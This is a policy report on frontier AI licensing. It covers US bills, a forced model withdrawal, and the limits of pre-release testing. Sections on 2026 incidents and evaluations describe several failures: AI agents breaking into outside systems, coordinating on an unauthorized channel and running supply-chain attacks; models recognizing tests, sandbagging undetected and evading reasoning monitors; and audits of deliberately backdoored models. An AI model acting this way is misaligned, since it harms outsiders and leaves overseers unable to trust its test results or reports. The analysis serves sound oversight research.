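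None of the American proposals had become law by December 1, 2026. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They take control in January 2027, when all bills the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but Trahan is now rewriting it and may proceed without Obernolte.

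Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and enforceable standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public.

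A binding license is still unlikely. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Which developers and models a license would reach

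Both American bills use computing power to decide which models to cover, because a developer knows it before training ends. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, matching a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only 10^26 two years from now, and the new model would not exceed the threshold.

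The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it. The department could therefore exempt older, weaker models, but it would need Congress to extend regulation to efficient new models that fall below the threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a broader or narrower definition of the models it covers, but Congress would have to approve the change.

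The financial thresholds in the FRONTIER Act leave another gap. A developer counts as large only if it has both earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. The outside assessments apply only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A startup that had spent $15 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from both the outside assessments and the annual audit. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the secretary could issue an emergency order, but the government might know very little about the company until something went wrong.

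The FRONTIER Act counts a model's original training together with any later changes, so a developer can't escape it by presenting a modified model as a small new one. Read literally, the Act could also treat a student who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model as a frontier developer and require the student to publish a report before sharing the result, though the Commerce Department is unlikely to enforce this against thousands of students. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient and generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less, but it can still be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

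When a developer changes its own model, the FRONTIER Act requires a new public report only if the modification is "substantial". The developer would decide whether it is, using criteria from the Commerce Department. Boeing had a similar incentive to understate changes in the 737 MAX, because treating MCAS as minor helped it avoid expensive pilot training.

Foreign developers fall under the American bills if they do business in the United States, and under the European rules if they offer their models in the EU. Either government could probably stop a foreign company from openly selling access to local customers, but could not easily stop people from downloading weights the company has published abroad. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights.

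Carpenter and Ezell therefore thought international coordination would matter more for AI than for drugs. They pointed out that strict rules don't always drive governments to undercut one another. European drug regulation was once looser than American, but it moved toward the American standard.

A frontier license would also not cover some dangerous specialized models. Anderljung and colleagues left out narrow models, such as those that search for toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens, because they thought more targeted laws would suit these models better. Even a perfect frontier license would therefore not prevent a catastrophe to which such a model contributed.

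### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the outside world and from one another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

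The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then contained them. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. No regulator required these pauses. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were largely treating the episode as "a giant oopsie" that required no new law.

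A license to release a model would not have applied, because the agents were being tested internally and had not been released to customers. Such a license could also make these accidents more common. Regulators would want to know whether a model can attack computer systems, and the most direct way to find out is to let it try under controlled conditions. If those controls fail, the required test causes the harm it was supposed to prevent.

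Other licenses deal with this problem by regulating the test as well as the product. The FDA controls human trials, and the owner of an amateur-built aircraft must make its first flights away from populated areas. A license to train or to operate could similarly require a developer to prove, before testing its agents, that they can't reach outside systems. It is easier for an inspector to check the barriers around a test than to predict what a model will do if they fail. But OpenAI apparently believed its agents were isolated, and an inspector might have believed it too.

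Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations dating back to April. It attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests, which inspectors might well have caught. In September, it disclosed a fourth hacking incident. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while still in training, before rules that begin with the final test would have applied.

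On paper, the FRONTIER Act would apply early enough, because it covers development and internal use. It would have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a frontier model. If the 72 hours began on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, ten days after the attack ended. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI took a week to recognize that the agents were its own. Earlier warning would have required better monitoring inside the company.

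The bill's emergency power might not have been available. A break-in at one company does far less harm than 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* pointed out that none of the recent incidents caused losses on that scale. The secretary would have had to argue that the attack showed that something far worse was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants Congress to let the government act earlier, when a company has a known gap in its safeguards but no catastrophe is imminent.

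### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

Even without a licensing law, the United States has already forced a company to withdraw frontier models. In June 2026, after Anthropic decided to expand access to its Claude Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it had to shut the models down completely because separating foreign nationals from other users was too complex.

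According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access to Fable stopped on June 12. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable returned with new safeguards that limited what it could do and switched users to weaker models more often.

The suspension shows that the government can withdraw a model quickly if it runs only on computers that the developer controls. Anthropic didn't have to track down customers' copies, unlike the FDA's inspectors, who had to find and collect the poisonous elixir in 1937. A company can also repair such a model for every user at once by adding new safeguards.

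This case doesn't show that withdrawing the models made anyone safer. The government acted after another private organization claimed to have found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable. The government published no expert assessment of how dangerous the jailbreak was, so outsiders can't judge how much harm the nineteen-day withdrawal prevented, or how much of the danger the new safeguards removed. The withdrawal also hurt everyone who had come to depend on the models. As more hospitals, banks and power companies use a model, switching it off becomes more dangerous, and the government may hesitate longer before doing so.

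Published weights are much harder to withdraw. If a developer released a frontier model for download and someone discovered a month later that it could help design a biological weapon, the government could order the developer to remove the official copy. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it, copy it and remove its safeguards. The government could prosecute some of them, but it could not be confident of finding every copy, and the developer could not fix those copies or see how people used them.

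The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders target the model's developer, so they might not cover another company running the downloaded weights. In that case, a 90-day order against the developer would achieve little. For published weights, the monitoring effect, m, may be close to zero, and most of the protection has to come before release. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before allowing a developer to publish weights than before allowing it to sell access.

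The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts publishing weights as deployment, so the developer would have to take part in the testing program first. The FRONTIER Act treats publication as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. Neither bill sets a higher standard for publishing weights, even though publication can't be reversed.

Stealing a model has the same result as publishing it, except that nobody reviews the release beforehand. Good security is therefore one of the few protections against theft a license could require.

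### Arbitrary standards, capture and weak agencies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the June suspension as a warning about government control of AI. An executive order had set up an officially voluntary testing program, yet the government shut down Anthropic's models by a method nobody in the industry had expected. Anthropic said it had tested the models with officials and received assurances they were safe. The government gave its evidence for reversing that judgment verbally. Cato fears that any agency with the power to block models will serve established companies or punish the president's opponents, and considers this especially dangerous for a product people use to express themselves.

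This is a strong argument against informal power, but a weaker one against a license with published rules. Cato accepts that even the FDA, whose approach it opposes for AI, makes decisions on technical grounds and gives companies due process. It wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits and a right of appeal. The FRONTIER Act contains several of these protections. The secretary would have to state the basis for an emergency order and the conditions for lifting it, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. The company could then go to court. But the bill makes emergency orders the exclusive federal tool only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so a president might still restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason.

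Anthropic's draft would close more of that gap by barring any official from halting a model without a judge. This rule would have protected Anthropic in June, which is a reason to examine the draft carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, so delay would be a smaller problem than proving to a court that a catastrophe is imminent when the evidence is ambiguous test results.

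Regulatory capture is a realistic danger, as the collusion between Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO showed. Both Japan and the United States eventually separated nuclear regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act would instead give authority over AI to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would be in charge. An independent agency would be better protected from the influence of the industry and the president, though it would take longer to build.

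Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), doubted that the government was ready to license AI. A regulator needs agreed standards for which models are safe enough, and the technical experts to apply them. Without these, a license may create paperwork that only large companies can afford, with little gain in safety. They raised similar doubts about registration, disclosure and audits, so choosing one of those instead wouldn't avoid the problem.

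Carpenter and Ezell reply that regulators can develop these abilities over time. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but most new drugs needed no safety review before sale until 1938. An AI regulator could similarly learn what to test for from registration and incident reports before it begins to approve or refuse models. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious weakness, because the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

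## How well tests before release find dangerous AI behavior

Even a regulator that knows what to test for must decide how much to trust a test result. Reviewers must use a different kind of test for each of three questions: what a frontier model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Testers measure what a model can do by giving it hard tasks. The security company Irregular, for example, has models attack real commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026 did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

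Astra can do the tasks it completed in testing, but its failures are much weaker evidence that it can't do the others. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. It may also refuse to help or deliberately hold back.

To learn what a model tends to do, testers put it in a situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does. They might give it a nearly impossible task and leave open a forbidden shortcut to the answer. If the model takes the shortcut, they know it will do so in at least one situation. A model that doesn't take it may still take a different shortcut, or the same one on the hundredth try. Misbehavior can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have misbehaved only after working out that the situation wasn't real.

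Testers check a model's safeguards by trying to jailbreak it. If they don't find a jailbreak in the time they have, one may still exist. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Testers who make 500 attempts have a 39 percent chance of finding a jailbreak, while users who make 10,000 attempts are almost certain to find one.

Testers can also misjudge what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's ChatGPT Agent by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The testers found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them. By the time they had analyzed the flaws further and built an attack that worked about half the time, the product was already on sale.

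### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and that tests catch half of those but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. These numbers are invented. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 25 of them pass. Of the 950 safe models, 855 pass. A model that has passed is therefore still dangerous with a probability of 2.8 percent:

25 / (25 + 855) ≈ 0.028

More generally, let p be the share of models that are dangerous and f the chance that the tests flag a safe one. With d again standing for the chance of detection:

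P(dangerous, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Passing the tests lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 2.8 percent, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The result depends heavily on p, the share of new models that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If p is 30 percent, a model that passes the same tests still has a 19 percent chance of being dangerous. A developer and a regulator who disagree about p will therefore disagree about how much risk remains after a model passes.

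In the original example, the tests flag 120 models, of which 95 are safe. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop almost four safe models for each dangerous one. It would come under pressure to find reasons to dismiss flags, which would reduce r, the chance that somebody acts on a hazard after finding it.

Running more tests may add little protection if the tests share a blind spot. If five tests each catch half of the dangerous models, and their misses are independent, only 1 dangerous model in 32 passes them all. But suppose half of the dangerous models have a flaw that shows up only in real use, and every test takes place in a simulation. The first test might catch all the other dangerous models, and the next four would then catch none.

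| Tests | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 25 | 855 | 2.8% |
| Five tests, independent misses and false alarms | About 1.6 | 561 | 0.3% |
| Five tests, same blind spot, independent false alarms | 25 | 561 | 4.3% |
| Five tests, same blind spot, same false alarms | 25 | 855 | 2.8% |

In the third row, a pass on all five tests is less reassuring than a pass on one, because the other four tests failed only safe models. A regulator should therefore care more about how different a developer's tests are from each other than about how many it has run.

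### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

Nobody can measure how often tests miss flaws in real frontier models, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. But researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a model with a hidden goal of exploiting weaknesses in how its trainers graded it. Three of four teams found the goal, but with so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 percent.

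*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides much more data. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 flaws, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

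When the agent could only talk to the model, it found the flaw in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent.

The table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which 5 percent of models are dangerous and tests wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones.

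| Audit | Flaws found | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, four human teams | 75% | 1.4% |
| AuditBench, conversation only | 35.5% | 3.6% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58.0% | 2.4% |
| AuditBench, best tool on the easiest models | 86.6% | 0.8% |
| AuditBench, average tool on the hardest models | 22.2% | 4.4% |

Real reviews may find flaws less often than this. The agent could assume that every model had a flaw, and a flaw planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges by itself. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model or a team of experts would probably find more flaws.

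AuditBench also shows that trying different methods can reveal more than repeating the same one. In one group of models, conversation exposed a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations. A tool that reads the model's internal activity raised this to 8, and two tools that generate varied prompts each raised it to 15.

All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the study could not measure false alarms. False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, and its partners prepared five models, two of which concealed some of their ability. Auditors spent 160 hours of work on the five models. They flagged all three honest models and cleared one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified only one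 model correctly.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to estimate a miss rate, and their sandbaggers had been built to fool auditors. They also found that training on a single correct answer from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. A reviewer can therefore learn what a model is able to do without first proving that it was hiding anything, although this method might fail on models that hide their abilities without having been built to do so. A license would have to give reviewers the right to train the model as well as question it.

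### What tests of Astra and its successor found

OpenAI's own tests identified Astra as a serious cyber hazard before its release. The company's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring inside the company, and with safeguards for customers.

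The company also tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of its tasks. It gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a honeypot, a tempting target that they were not supposed to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

Astra had passed one test of whether it respects limits, but it failed when AISI tested for similar behavior. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra engaged in supply chain attacks on outsiders, meaning it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people use.

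When AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. A reviewer who ran that version of the test 100 times would have had a 67 percent chance of seeing no attack.

AISI published a fuller account on September 28. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in OpenAI's report. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the version of Astra that customers use should be much less likely to behave this way.

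OpenAI described AISI's earlier findings in the safety report it published on the day of the release. The company therefore knew about the hazard and decided for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. A licensing authority might have agreed, but it would have had to make that judgment and be accountable for it.

In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than its predecessor or OpenAI had become more cautious after the summer's break-ins. Either way, tests before release kept the model from the public,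 and no license was involved. A license should get credit only for hazards that a developer would otherwise have missed or tolerated.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass any number of them. This is the most worrying blind spot that the tests share, and evidence is growing that models do recognize tests.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a nearly final version of Astra for three days. At high reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be under test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. These figures count only written suspicions, so they may understate how often the models suspect a test.

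Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were little evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere, because Astra so often recognized that it was being tested and Apollo had so little time for testing.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes noticed real errors in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they don't exist, AISI's results overstate the danger. But a model that believes its targets are simulated could still do harm if it is mistaken. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real systems as simulated before taking unauthorized actions.

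One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to coding agents and had Astra continue them, with another model simulating the computer's responses. Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Its actions received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags. Astra therefore probably behaves better than Sol in ordinary office work, but such work offers few opportunities to cause a catastrophe.

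*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulations that no tested model could reliably tell from real use. That result is from April, before Astra existed. Test designers will have to repeat this check for each new model, since newer models may recognize simulations that earlier ones could not.

### Capabilities that appear with more time or better tools

In December 2026 AISI reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no planted route for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network's research section in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

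Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429, while GPT-6.2's was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. A reviewer who stopped each run after a day would have seen Astra fail in at least half of its runs, and might have concluded that the network was too hard for it. AISI thinks that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results further. It had already found that raising the limit on computing power changes both how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to advance.

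The test also made the attack easier than it should have been, because a configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network directly and there were no human defenders. The result doesn't show that Astra could take over a typical company's network, which might be easier or harder.

Measurements of a model's abilities are also less reliable for longer tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It described its estimates in June as not robust. A regulator that had set a limit of, say, 40 hours could not have reliably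 told which models exceeded it.

Models can also get a high score without having the skill being tested. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Someone therefore has to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones, and the record of a 42-hour run is very long.

### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check this text for signs of bad intentions. This is valuable evidence in addition to the model's behavior, because a model may behave perfectly while its reasoning shows that it is doing so only to pass the test.

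In tests where the true answer was known, OpenAI found that a monitor that read only the model's reasoning was worse at identifying what Astra had done than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. It largely disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long, though a few tests still showed a gap. Monitors given only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given all the available information generally did worse.

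Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, monitors failed to notice. OpenAI admitted that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it," according to *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy. *Transformer* also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

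OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it mostly measures the model's ability to hide things rather than its tendency to do so. AISI also found no sign that Astra sabotaged safety research on its own initiative. But Astra can underperform without being noticed, so this negative result deserves less weight than it would have a year earlier. Behavioral tests and checks of reasoning are more useful together when one can reveal what the other misses, and the decline in monitoring has reduced that advantage.

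### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control hazards

Cyber capability is the easiest major hazard to detect before release. Testers can build a network, let the model attack it and check whether it got in. They can repeat the test hundreds of times without hurting anyone, as long as the network stays isolated. But they can't see how real attackers would use the model or how well real defenders would respond.

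Biological hazards are harder to assess. A tester can ask a model difficult questions about viruses but can't ethically let a volunteer use it to make a dangerous virus. Reviewers therefore rely on substitutes such as written exams and harmless laboratory work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported AISI's finding in 2025 that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and were bringing advanced laboratory skills within reach of laypeople. Such results can justify strong safeguards, but they don't measure how likely a malicious person would be to succeed. Once a developer accepts that its model could provide dangerous knowledge, safety depends mainly on whether the safeguards hold, and testers can't prove that they will by searching for jailbreaks and finding none.

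Tests before release may also be a poor guide to what a published biological model can do after people train it further. AISI found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models was effective, but that further training could undo some of the benefit.

Tests before release are least able to reveal loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Testers can check whether a model has the skills this would require, such as hacking or copying itself to other computers. But the model may use those skills only when it has a real opportunity, which no simulation reproduces convincingly. The behavior could also be extremely rare, and a model that would try to escape might also try to pass the test by behaving well. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In 10 of 122 runs of one AISI challenge, agents took unauthorized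 action against real people or organizations.

Smaller failures of the same kind are more visible, and testers have learned from them where to look. AISI based its supply chain test on attacks that models had recently made on real software projects. It considers past incidents a valuable guide but says that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an urgent unsolved problem.

### Why testing may improve

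Some attacks on AI systems have become harder. AISI's experts have bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but by late 2025 the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours. OpenAI reports that hidden instructions in web pages and documents misled Astra in 0.21 percent of its tests, down from 3.77 percent for the previous model. Attackers with enough time still succeed, but many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience.

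Methods for finding hidden flaws are also becoming easier to improve. Before AuditBench, researchers had only a handful of models to test them on, so they couldn't tell whether a new tool worked in general. They can now measure its success on 56 models and see which flaws it misses. AI auditors may make better use of the tools as they become more capable. In many of the failed investigations, the auditor had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, a mistake that a stronger model should make less often.

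Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could eventually give reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves during tests, but results so far are mixed. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on those trained most thoroughly to conceal their flaws. The auditors looking for models that deliberately underperform found that internal measurements correctly indicated deception in one model but raised false alarms on others.

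It is reasonable to expect d to rise for hazards that testers already know about, but much less so for unknown hazards or for models that can recognize a test. Testers also need harder tests as models improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

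## Estimating the share of AI catastrophe risk a license could remove

A license's efficacy share, E, depends on seven numbers, including the accuracy of testing, d. Nobody has measured any of them for frontier AI. Researchers have published several judgments of how far the risk of an AI catastrophe could fall, but none includes an estimate of how much a license would contribute.

### What experts and economists have estimated

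In a 2024 survey, experts rated how effective measures ranging from safety drills to advance registration of large training runs would be against dangers such as the disruption of critical sectors. Such ratings can be used to rank measures, but a measure rated "effective" could remove 10 percent of the risk or 90 percent.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of law and policy. The experts considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions the least promising, and a license would probably combine all three. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But they were partly judging what was desirable and feasible, and a law that Congress is unlikely to pass could still have a high E if passed. They also answered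 in early 2025, long before the break-ins of 2026.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues come closer to a usable number in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe (such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years, both under business as usual and if companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

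The average probability fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, a reduction of 44 percent, and from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, a reduction of 43 percent. For misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, it fell from 17 to 9 percent, or by almost half.

The description of the second world was deliberately short, so each expert could imagine a different set of measures. A strict license might achieve more than pragmatic efforts, or it might be one small part of them. The probabilities may also be far too high. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe have produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Such an error would matter less for E, which is a ratio and can be right even if both probabilities are too high by the same factor.

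For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Under the same assumption, it fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

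These measures together would remove 68 percent of the risk, or 89 percent of the part that AI had added:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

A license for AI models could require the safeguards but not the DNA screening. Screening also works no matter which model the attacker used, including models that no license covers.

Forecasts about AI and biology have a mixed record. Most participants in a Forecasting Research Institute study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The institute later collected predictions about a randomized trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the results more accurately than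 the biosecurity and virology experts.

The closest published figure for a license's effect comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the group's example of a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the example, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without the regime and about 40 percent with it, so the regime would reduce the risk by about 47 percent (E = 0.47). Gan calls these numbers judgments and uses them as inputs to an economic model.

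Gan also considers a case in which the initial probability is 25 percent and the regime lowers it to 10 percent, which makes E 0.60. The regime is equally strong in both cases. It removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard, H, which is related to the probability of catastrophe, P, by:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

When a catastrophe is very likely, preventing one often leaves another that would still happen. The same license therefore removes a smaller share of the risk than it would if catastrophe were less likely.

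Economists who ask how much society should spend on AI safety also need a value for how much risk the spending removes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, writes the risk of extinction after spending x as:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, α is how quickly spending lowers the risk, and φ is the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. Jones sets φ at 0.5 in his main case and varies it from 0 to 1 in a large set of simulations. In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This makes E 0.33, but that figure depends on the φ he assumed.

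In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a risky future with one in which yearly spending has removed the risk completely. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk, even if it is low. This comparison does not show how much society should pay for a measure that removes only a fifth of the risk.

| Source | What reduces the risk | Risk before and after | Implied reduction |
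|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Unspecified pragmatic efforts | 21.5% to 12% over five years (dangerous capabilities) | 44% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Private weights, jailbreak protection and DNA screening | 1.25% to 0.4% a year (epidemics) | 68% |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | Government cap on each company's assessed risk | 75% to 40% | 47% |
| Jones | Spending of 15.8% of GDP a year | 1% to 0.67% | 33%, with a ceiling of 50% by assumption |
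| Growiec and Prettner | Permanent yearly spending | Any risk to zero | 100% by assumption |

### A worked example

The efficacy formula at least shows where a number comes from, so that readers can change the parts they disagree with. Every input in this example is illustrative. Suppose the license reaches 80 percent of the risk (c = 0.8), and developers remove a tenth of that by what they do to qualify (i = 0.1). Of the remaining risk, 70 percent arises after the gate (t = 0.7). Reviewers detect 40 percent of the hazards (d = 0.4), and somebody fixes or blocks 80 percent of those they detect (r = 0.8). The gate effect is then:

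g = 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224

Suppose also that monitoring removes a fifth of what is left (m = 0.2), and that the license creates new risk equal to 3 percent of the original (a = 0.03). Then:

E = 0.8 × [1 − (0.9 × 0.776 × 0.8)] − 0.03 ≈ 0.32

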